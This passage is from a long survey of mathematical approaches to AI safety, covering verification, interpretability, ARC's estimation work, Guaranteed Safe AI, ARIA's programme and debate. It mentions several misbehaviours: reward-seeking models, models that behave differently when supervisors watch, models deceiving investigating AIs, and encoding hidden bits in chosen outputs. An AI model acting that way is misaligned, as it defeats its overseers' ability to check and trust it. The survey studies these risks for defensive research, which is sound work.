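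Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. The documents may also have favoured one party in ways the researchers did not notice, and on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had read. Most importantly, the upward trend comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This is only one course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every such run produces reward-seekers.

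The experiment also does not show why a model follows its grader. The model might value reward for its own sake, or it might want to avoid modification so it can pursue something else later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes further motives, such as seeking reward for the whole episode and seeking whatever reinforces the current action. Models with these different motives can behave the same way in training but differently once the grader is gone.

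### The missing theorem

A theorem that predicted a system's goals would start from the architecture, the training data and the update rule. For a goal g and a set E of environments, including some unlike any in training, it would state that

Pr(the trained policy pursues g to within η in every environment in E) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random starting weights and the order of the data, and η is the largest allowed shortfall from the best policy for g. This would provide a priori confidence, meaning justified confidence in a system's safety before anyone trains it. Stating the goal as performance in particular environments avoids having to identify a unique inner motive, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone cannot do.

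A weaker theorem might be enough, such as the bound C × R that Bengio and colleagues proved for their predictor. Here R is the largest share of dangerous settings among random ones with equal loss, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. Singular learning theory could help estimate R. If dangerous solutions had a λ larger by 3 than safe ones, their share among settings with K near 10⁻⁴ would be around 10⁻¹², ignoring constant factors. If they had the smaller λ, their share would be close to 1. Bounding C would still require a theory of gradient descent.

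For linear policies, a theorem of the stronger kind exists. Suppose an agent's inputs are a constant 1 and a signal that is c if the coin is to its right and −c if it is to its left. The agent moves right if a weighted sum of the two inputs is positive, and left otherwise. In training the coin is always to the right, so every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (1, c) to the weights. After long training, the weights are close to a large multiple of (1, c), whatever they were at the start. When the coin is on the left, the sum is then a positive multiple of 1 − c², so the agent still moves right if c = 0.5 but goes left to the coin if c = 2.

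The way the designer encodes the input therefore decides the agent's goal, and the agent follows the stronger signal. Experiments with more complex agents suggest something similar. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 training pipelines, tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how goals generalise.

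In Levine's version of the coin problem, the task is to find the probability that a two-layer network learns to move right if the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of training episodes. The answer should depend on ε, the network's width and the encoding. Theorems cover some limits in which the width goes to infinity, but for finite networks the problem is open even with ε = 0 and only two hidden units.

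## Proving properties of a trained network

After training, the weights define exactly which function the network computes, so a developer no longer has to predict what it will learn. Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about those fixed weights, usually of the form "for every input in the set X, the output lies in the set Y". Such a proof can cover far more cases than any test. For example, if X contains every image that differs from one small colour photograph by at most one brightness step in each of its 3,072 numbers, it has up to 3^3,072 members, or about 10^1,466.

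### Pushing bounds through the layers

Most units in these networks compute a weighted sum z and then apply ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The simplest verifier starts with a lowest and highest value for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. The final range always contains the true range but may be much wider.

Suppose a network with one input x between 0 and 1 computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. The verifier records only that each term lies in [0, 1], not that both terms come from the same x. It therefore has to allow 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, and its range for the output is [−1, 1]. Every layer of a deep network can add slack of this kind, until the bounds are too loose to prove anything useful.

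Better verifiers bound each unit by linear functions of the input. In the example, ReLU(x) equals x throughout [0, 1], and x − x is exactly 0. If x can be anywhere in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) bends at 0, and the best straight-line bounds give an output range of [−0.5, 0.5]. The verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem at x = 0 and bounds each part separately. Both terms are 0 on one side and x on the other, so the range is again exactly 0. The running time depends on how many units need splitting, because 50 units can produce 2^50 cases, about 10^15, unless the bounds eliminate most of them early.

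Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means setting each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause holds. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = b = 0 and c = 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A network can count the failed clauses by adding up such terms. It can also check that each variable is 0 or 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at those two values and positive between them. Proving that no input passes both checks amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution. So unless P = NP, no verifier can handle every network in polynomial time, although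 many particular networks may be easy to verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest annual contest between verifiers. The test networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and some of the properties to be proved about it allow only one pixel to change, so its inclusion does not mean that anyone can verify it in general. The two networks in the benchmark for transformers, the architecture behind language models, have at most 76,000 parameters, and their creators used fewer layers and a simpler design to make verification feasible. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of the largest network in the contest and 13 million times the size of the larger transformer.

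Networks are also easier to verify if developers train them for it, but this makes them less accurate. One classifier in the contest labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, could prove that 66.0% keep their correct label under any change of up to two brightness steps per number. Another network of the same design labels 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35.5% keep their correct label under any change of up to eight steps. Across six such networks, 5% of the verification attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

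The verifiers have bugs of their own. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold for the program that runs. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

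The properties are much narrower than "this system is safe". One benchmark concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks. A language model first converts the user's question into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then decides whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a machine. The verifier proves that the small network gives the same answer throughout a box of values around known rephrasings. The proof does not cover the language model, rephrasings outside the box, or what the chatbot then replies.

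### Features in superposition

A proof could be much shorter if someone knew what algorithm the weights implement. The algorithm is hard to find, partly because a network's concepts, or features, rarely match its individual units. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

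Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, with directions f₁ to f₅ pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are active, the network stores f₁ + f₂. To read feature 1, it takes the inner product of this sum with f₁, which gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1. The reading for feature 2 is also 1.31, and the three inactive features have negative readings, which a ReLU turns into 0. But if features 1 and 3 are active, their readings are both 0.19, while the inactive feature 2 has a reading of 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once and their directions interfere little.

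In high dimensions there is much more room. The number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the dimension. The theory of compressed sensing shows when a reader can recover the active features exactly. Let x list the strengths of m features, at most s of them nonzero, and let the network store y = Φx in n dimensions, where the columns of Φ are the feature directions. Suppose that for some δ < 1/√2,

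(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Φx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most 2s nonzero entries. Then, among all vectors z with Φz = y, the true x is the only one for which the sum of absolute values |z₁| + … + |z_m| is smallest, and a computer can find it efficiently.

The condition involves 2s because the difference between two distinct candidates, each with s active features, has at most 2s nonzero entries. If both produced the same y, Φ would send that difference to zero, which would contradict the left-hand inequality. A random Φ satisfies the condition with high probability once n is larger than a constant times s log(m/s). For a million features with 50 active at a time, s ln(m/s) is about 495, so a few thousand dimensions may be enough.

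The theorem assumes that Φ is known, but the feature directions of a trained network are not known in advance. Researchers have to infer both the directions and the strengths from recorded values of y, a problem called dictionary learning. If the features are exactly sparse and appear in sufficiently varied combinations, the recordings determine the directions, apart from their order and scale. Features in real networks tend to occur together, which breaks the assumption of varied combinations.

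A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary by reconstructing the recordings, with a penalty on the sum of the strengths it uses. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always occur together with strength 1. Describing them separately takes strengths that sum to 1 + 1 = 2. A single merged direction, also of length 1, describes the same recordings with strength √2 ≈ 1.41, so training favors merging them. If the two features were "the user wants help" and "a supervisor is watching", and they stopped occurring together only after release, the merged direction would not show which one was present, even though that would be the most important thing to know.

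According to Levine, the directions that sparse autoencoders find are often easier to interpret than individual units. This shows that the network's recorded activity can be described briefly using these directions, but to find out whether the network itself uses them, researchers have to change the activity along a direction and see whether the behaviour changes. In experiments of this kind, researchers found a single direction in each of several chat models that turns refusal of users' requests on or off. These results are evidence only about the inputs tested, and a proof would have to cover all other inputs too.

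### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a network into a proof about all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible sequences.

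Each network has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. The researchers found that the attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and that the layer copies whatever gets the most weight. They then wrote 102 programs that use different amounts of this explanation to calculate a lower bound on accuracy, and proved that the bound is valid for any parameter values of this architecture. The bound therefore holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will be low.

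| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a lemma about averages. If the network is right on every sequence that contains only the largest number, the last number and one other number from the original sequence, then it is right on the original too. The third is shorter still because it considers the parts of the network separately and assumes the worst about how they combine. The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% and the loose bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) have the same cause. Bounding two terms separately lets a shared quantity take a different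 value in each.

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that followed the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework, uses this relationship to grade explanations of networks. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Three of the matrices that determine attention each equal a very simple matrix plus small errors. These errors barely matter in the real network, but nobody knows a short explanation for why they don't reinforce one another. A proof therefore has to assume that they do, which makes the bound on the error orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee worthless. This happened in a one-layer network doing a task that a child could do. Such errors have many more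 chances to compound in a deep network. Running every input instead is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 fragments.

### The presumption of independence

If noise has no pattern, it may be reasonable to assume without proof that it mostly cancels. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to make such reasoning precise. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed formalising the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation.

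Number theorists often estimate probabilities with heuristic arguments. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independently prime, both would be prime with probability 1/13.8², or about 0.0052. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate to 0.0105. Accounting for divisibility by 3 reduces it to 0.0079, and accounting for the larger primes reduces it to 0.0069. Each new argument can overturn the previous estimate, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever else one learns.

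ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies the idea to rare failures of AI systems. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the rate of each condition.

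The assumption may be false. If one hidden plan makes the model satisfy all three conditions together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC's response is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an outcome that would be extremely unlikely by chance must have a reason, and that someone could give the estimator that reason as advice.

Neyman proposed a formal version in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a 2^−n chance of giving such an output. The expected number that do is therefore 2^n, and the chance that none do is about e^(−2^n), or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. The conjecture is that some efficient checker accepts every circuit with this property when given suitable short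 advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives. The advice need not amount to a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept the remaining 1%.

Advice may be impossible to find in a trained network's weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does on each input, and a network's weights could in principle be scrambled too. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

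### Results on random networks

ARC's working goal since 2025 has been to match random sampling with "mechanistic" estimates, which are made without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose the only information about a network that outputs 0 or 1 is a rough argument that its average output is 0. The network is then tested on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 each time. The mechanistic estimate of its average output becomes 100/2ⁿ, whereas random sampling would give 1. Concluding mechanistically that the network always outputs 1 would require a reason that covers the untested inputs. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", so its general principle is not yet an exact conjecture.

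In 2025, ARC found estimators of this kind that are competitive with sampling for several random problems, such as how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to wide networks with random weights. The method describes the inputs by their means, correlations and higher-order statistics called cumulants, then calculates how each layer changes these, without running any inputs through the network. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

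They proved that for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same average error, provided the target error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks 256 units wide, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

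The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output unit exceeds a high threshold, using the compute needed for 5,695 random samples. That many samples are useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their new method had a typical error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, with a probability of about two in a million, and it remained better than the alternatives down to about two in a hundred million.

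Depth is still a problem for these estimates. In 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve them, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first phase used networks 32 layers deep, and one entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, reports that carefully chosen samples worked better than refinements of the mechanistic approach. This is one competitor's experience, but it fits Wu and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls with depth. The second phase, which closed in October, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

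Trained networks are harder because training creates the correlations that the method ignores. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described experiments on transformers with one to four layers, in which methods that use the network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling. Full understanding remains rare even for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

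### What one would prove about a large model

If these methods worked for a large model M, the natural target would be ARC's bound on the chance of catastrophe,

Pr(C(M(x)) = 1) ≤ ε for inputs x drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of inputs in use and C is a function that equals 1 if an output is catastrophic. The bound would have to be extremely small. A model that gives a billion answers a day gives 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year, so keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1% requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

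ARC is willing to learn D from samples because training may have shaped the model to fool people, but nothing has shaped the data to do so. This seems reasonable for inputs from ordinary users, but not for inputs from attackers, who choose them to cause failures. C is even harder to obtain. ARC suggests building it from a team of existing AI models that investigate each output, but a more capable model might deceive them, and the theorem would then bound only the catastrophes that the team can recognise. ARC describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of its research agenda.

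A narrower property might be easier to state. Suppose two inputs x and x′ describe the same situation, except that x contains signs that people are watching and x′ does not. One could try to prove that for every such pair, the model's chance of taking a harmful action differs by at most η. The rate of harm without supervision would then be at most the rate under supervision plus η, so laboratory tests would be evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The contest's new specification language can already express properties that compare several runs of the same network. Defining the pairs is the difficult part, because a capable model might infer that people are watching from a date, a file name or a task that seems too convenient.

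## Guarantees for AI acting in the physical world

Nobody can yet prove much about the weights of a large model, but a developer can check the model's proposed actions instead. The model might propose a flight plan or a schedule for a power grid, and a separate program would carry out the proposal only if it came with a proof of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of designs and described its three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

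The world-model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification scores each policy from 0 to 1 in that model, such as by the probability that a flight breaks no rule. The verifier calculates or bounds the score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

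| Level | World-model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests |
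| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed: the specification holds in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Estimates that converge given unlimited computation |
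| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a level-9 proof about a level-1 simulator is only as reliable as the simulator. They give a formula for how model errors weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99% after 100 seconds but only 0.02% after a day.

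A proposal that passes every check can also do something its users would object to. For example, a model that picks one of 1,000 acceptable delivery schedules could encode about ten bits of hidden information in its choice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, which leaves the model only one bit, the choice between answering and declining. Few practical problems have unique solutions, so Ammann also allows a weaker rule that limits the number of bits. A commenter pointed out that the model's response time could carry information too.

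### Proof-carrying machines

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They therefore propose that computers run powerful AI only if the program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check it.

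Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on, so proofs about software are not enough. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it works as specified and reveals tampering. Engineers would combine these into larger systems and derive each system's proof from the proofs of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues list some early products that would not need a model of society, such as AI chips that work only in a permitted place or until a set date.

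The plan also includes replacing neural networks with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated tool that extracted the algorithm from a small network that had learned to add numbers, and wrote it in Python. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition has an exact specification, unlike most tasks people use large models for.

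### Writing rules about behaviour over time

Engineers write specifications for moving systems in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The delivery drone's specification could be:

always (over a road → height ≥ 20 m) and eventually, within 15 minutes, (box within 2 m of the address).

A recording of a flight can show exactly when the drone breaks the first rule. Without the 15-minute limit, no finite recording could show that it had broken the second, because the box might still arrive. Probabilistic versions of the logic can also require that the whole formula hold with probability at least 0.999999.

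Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for a higher score. They also propose, as a starting point, that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a drone delivers the wrong medicine, an outcome with utility 0.5, when it could have delivered the right one. The drone has caused harm if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.4, so applying the definition still requires someone to choose the default.

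### A barrier for the drone

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. Suppose the drone has an "AI" mode, in which a neural network chooses a vertical acceleration u between −3 and 3 metres per second squared, and a "climb" mode, which fixes u at 3. In both modes,

dh/dt = v and dv/dt = u + w,

where h is the height, v is the vertical speed (negative when the drone descends) and w is the effect of the wind. The model assumes that w stays between −1 and 1 but assigns no probabilities within that range.

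In climb mode, the drone slows its descent by at least 2 metres per second squared, so it needs at most v²/4 metres to stop. Define

B = h − 20 − v²/4 when v is negative, and B = h − 20 otherwise.

B is a barrier function, a certificate that the drone stays out of the forbidden region. The drone starts with B above zero and switches to climb mode whenever B falls to zero. During a descent,

dB/dt = v − (v/2)(dv/dt) = v(1 − ½ dv/dt).

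In climb mode dv/dt is at least 2, so the bracket is zero or negative. Since v is negative, the product is never negative, and B cannot fall below zero. The height therefore never falls below 20 metres.

This proof covers infinitely many flights without simulating any. It assumes nothing about the neural network, so it holds even if the network is enormous or adversarial. A drone descending at 6 metres per second switches at a height of 29 metres. If a gust then pushes it down with w = −1.5, which is outside the assumed range, the drone needs 12 metres to stop and sinks to 17 metres.

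Real controllers act at intervals, so they have to check a little way ahead. If this one acts every tenth of a second, the drone could drop another 0.62 metres and speed up to 6.4 metres per second before the next check, so it must switch at about 30.9 metres. Ammann describes a general version of this arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier only has to prove that a simpler backup could still recover after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller is safe in the long run.

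### Certificates for random systems

Some uncertainty does come with probabilities. Suppose a drone is d metres from a no-fly zone, and each second the wind and its controller together move it one metre further away with probability 0.6 or one metre closer with probability 0.4. Let V(d) = (2/3)^d. The expected value of V after one second is

0.6 × (2/3)^(d+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(d−1) = (0.4 + 0.6) × (2/3)^d = V(d).

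V is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current value. It is also never negative and equals 1 at the edge of the zone. If the drone stops when it reaches the edge, the probability that it has done so by any given time is at most the expected value of V at that time. That expected value never exceeds V's starting value, (2/3)^d, so the chance of ever reaching the zone is at most (2/3)^d. For a drone that starts 35 metres away, this is below one in a million.

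The same certificate works if the chance of moving away is unknown and can change every second, as long as it is always at least 0.6, because raising that chance only lowers the expected value of V. This is an example of imprecise probability, which uses a set of distributions instead of a single one, as infra-Bayesianism does. If the true chance is 0.55, the certificate is invalid, and the risk from 35 metres is about 0.09%, about 1,300 times the calculated figure.

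Rules that require something to happen eventually need a different certificate, such as a quantity that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its goal. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

These examples have one or two variables, so a person can find the certificates by hand. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network as the certificate. A checker then searches for states where the required inequality fails, and the researchers add any it finds to the training data. The checker must still verify the final network over the whole state space, which brings back the scaling problems of neural network verification. But a certificate can be much smaller than the AI system whose actions it constrains.

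### A common language for models

Modelling a power grid might require differential equations for its generators, a random process for demand and a discrete model for its switches. ARIA hopes to combine such models using category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C gives an arrow from A to C, and when three arrows follow one another, the result is the same whichever adjacent pair is combined first. In a model of a machine, the objects could be kinds of signal and the arrows could be components that turn one kind into another.

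Ammann argues that electronic circuits, hybrid automata and many other modelling notations are diagrams in this sense, so one language could express them all. Ammann compares this language to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases. With such a language, mathematicians would prove once, for a whole class of models, which properties of the parts carry over when engineers connect them.

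Such theorems matter because components that are safe individually can be unsafe when combined. Suppose a navigation unit's error is at most 1 plus a times the speed controller's error, and the controller's error is at most 1 plus b times the navigation unit's. If both errors start at zero, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the navigation error stays below 1.5/(1 − 0.2) = 1.875. If a = 2 and b = 0.6, the errors can amplify each other without limit, even though both components meet their specifications. Together, the two limits bound the errors only if ab is below 1.

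Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a funded project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles into a stable state. Control engineers already have many theorems of this kind for particular types of system. Category theory could make these theorems easier to reuse across types of system, but it cannot correct an inaccurate model of demand.

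### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed and first directed, began in mid-2024. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. In ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, powerful AI would stay inside a secure facility and produce narrower applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for its own setting. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) aimed for verifiers at levels 7 to 9, so it accepted some estimates that are correct only in the limit.

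ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems because general ones had improved faster than expected. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the £18 million to tools that any AI agent could use to write models and check proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems, though existing projects could finish. According to Ammann's programme page, one reason was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. People can use openly available AI without passing it through a gatekeeper, in which case the gatekeeper can't protect anyone from it.

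Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and set out the new plan in the May 2026 thesis. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before and aims instead to make society more resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components and for other teams to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

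Cybersecurity suits these methods because much of a program's environment is also digital, so a model of it can be nearly exact. Formally verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), have already withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The tests used real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, the effort of writing proofs grew too fast as systems got larger.

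The projects ARIA funded have so far produced more theory than working guarantees. The theory includes the paper by Capucci and Myers and the regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents. In one applied project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their processes mathematically and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but it has not yet produced a guarantee about a supply chain in operation. ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have tested the original design, so the change is not evidence that the design would have failed.

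### Whether the proofs reach the real world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the worst dangers from AI involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model adequately. Dickson points out that engineers had formally verified onboard software for the mission that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but had no proof that the spacecraft would land. A leading biological simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years.

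Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being precise. The conclusions from the drone's model hold as long as the wind stays within the stated range, even though the model does not predict the wind. For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require predicting the course of a disease.

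This answers the claim that only a complete simulation is enough, but it does not show that a useful approximation exists for every danger. For example, the cell-entry test does not cover sequences that code for toxins. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro suggests that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. It is much easier to prove that a machine follows such a list, but the safety of the sequences then depends on the board's judgement.

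People are harder to approximate. Dalrymple and colleagues would model a person as a set of possible behaviours and require safety under all of them. Suppose a drone needs ten seconds to land and cannot stop once it starts. If anyone nearby might run towards it at 8 metres per second, it needs 80 metres of clear ground in every direction, which few gardens have. A smaller set of behaviours would allow more landings but would require evidence that people stay within it.

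Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to endanger humanity, people should be able to build world-models accurate enough to stop them. But guaranteeing safety is harder than attacking, because the guarantee has to cover every plan a system might try, while the system needs only one that works.

Dickson's second objection is that, in the near term, developers will not have good enough data about the starting state of the world for most AI threats. Scientists who mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that exact predictions need exact starting data, but a guarantee often needs only bounds. This holds for the drone, which can switch to climb mode a metre earlier if its height reading can be wrong by up to a metre. Bounds help less when nobody knows which facts matter, as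 with a chemical that might be toxic to people in some unknown way.

Even a correct proof might describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the circuits match the design and contain no hidden back door, and expects that this would require continuous physical inspection. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication on tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular system. Authentication can show that the drone is running the verified software, but not that a worn motor still provides 3 metres per second squared of lift. Aircraft operators deal with such problems through inspection and maintenance, so a guarantee would be more expensive but still possible.

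Ammann would also monitor systems while they run and switch to a backup if the data stopped fitting the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) criticises papers that over-claim, calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. Monitoring is useful when the guarantee is conditional, because it checks one of the conditions. But the backup also relies on assumptions. A monitor that detected the gust of −1.5 would switch the drone to climb mode, whose proof depends on the same wind limit.

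Hatfield-Dodds also objects more broadly that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann concedes much of this and does not expect the approach to produce safe chatbots or to work where outcomes depend on what particular individuals do, but argues that secure software, power grids and water supplies would still greatly reduce the damage a hostile person or AI system could cause. That is a good reason to build them, but proving that a power grid is secure does not limit what an AI system does elsewhere.

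## Checking work that the checker could not do

A flight plan with a proof attached is easy to check because someone has written its specification in logic. For much of what people want from AI, such as a legal contract or a plan for an experiment, the only specification is a careful reader's judgment, and nobody has time to read everything carefully. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied the related problem of how someone with little computing power can get reliable answers from a powerful machine that may lie.

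An interactive proof is an exchange between an untrusted prover and a weak verifier. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability. For example, a prover might claim that two road maps show different networks, not the same network with its junctions renumbered. The verifier secretly picks one map at random, renumbers its junctions and asks which map it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

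In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer with unlimited time can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. The verifier needs the exact code of the computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the theorem becomes false if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person who judges whether a clause in a contract is fair. Adding a second prover removes this limitation.

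### One branch of the argument

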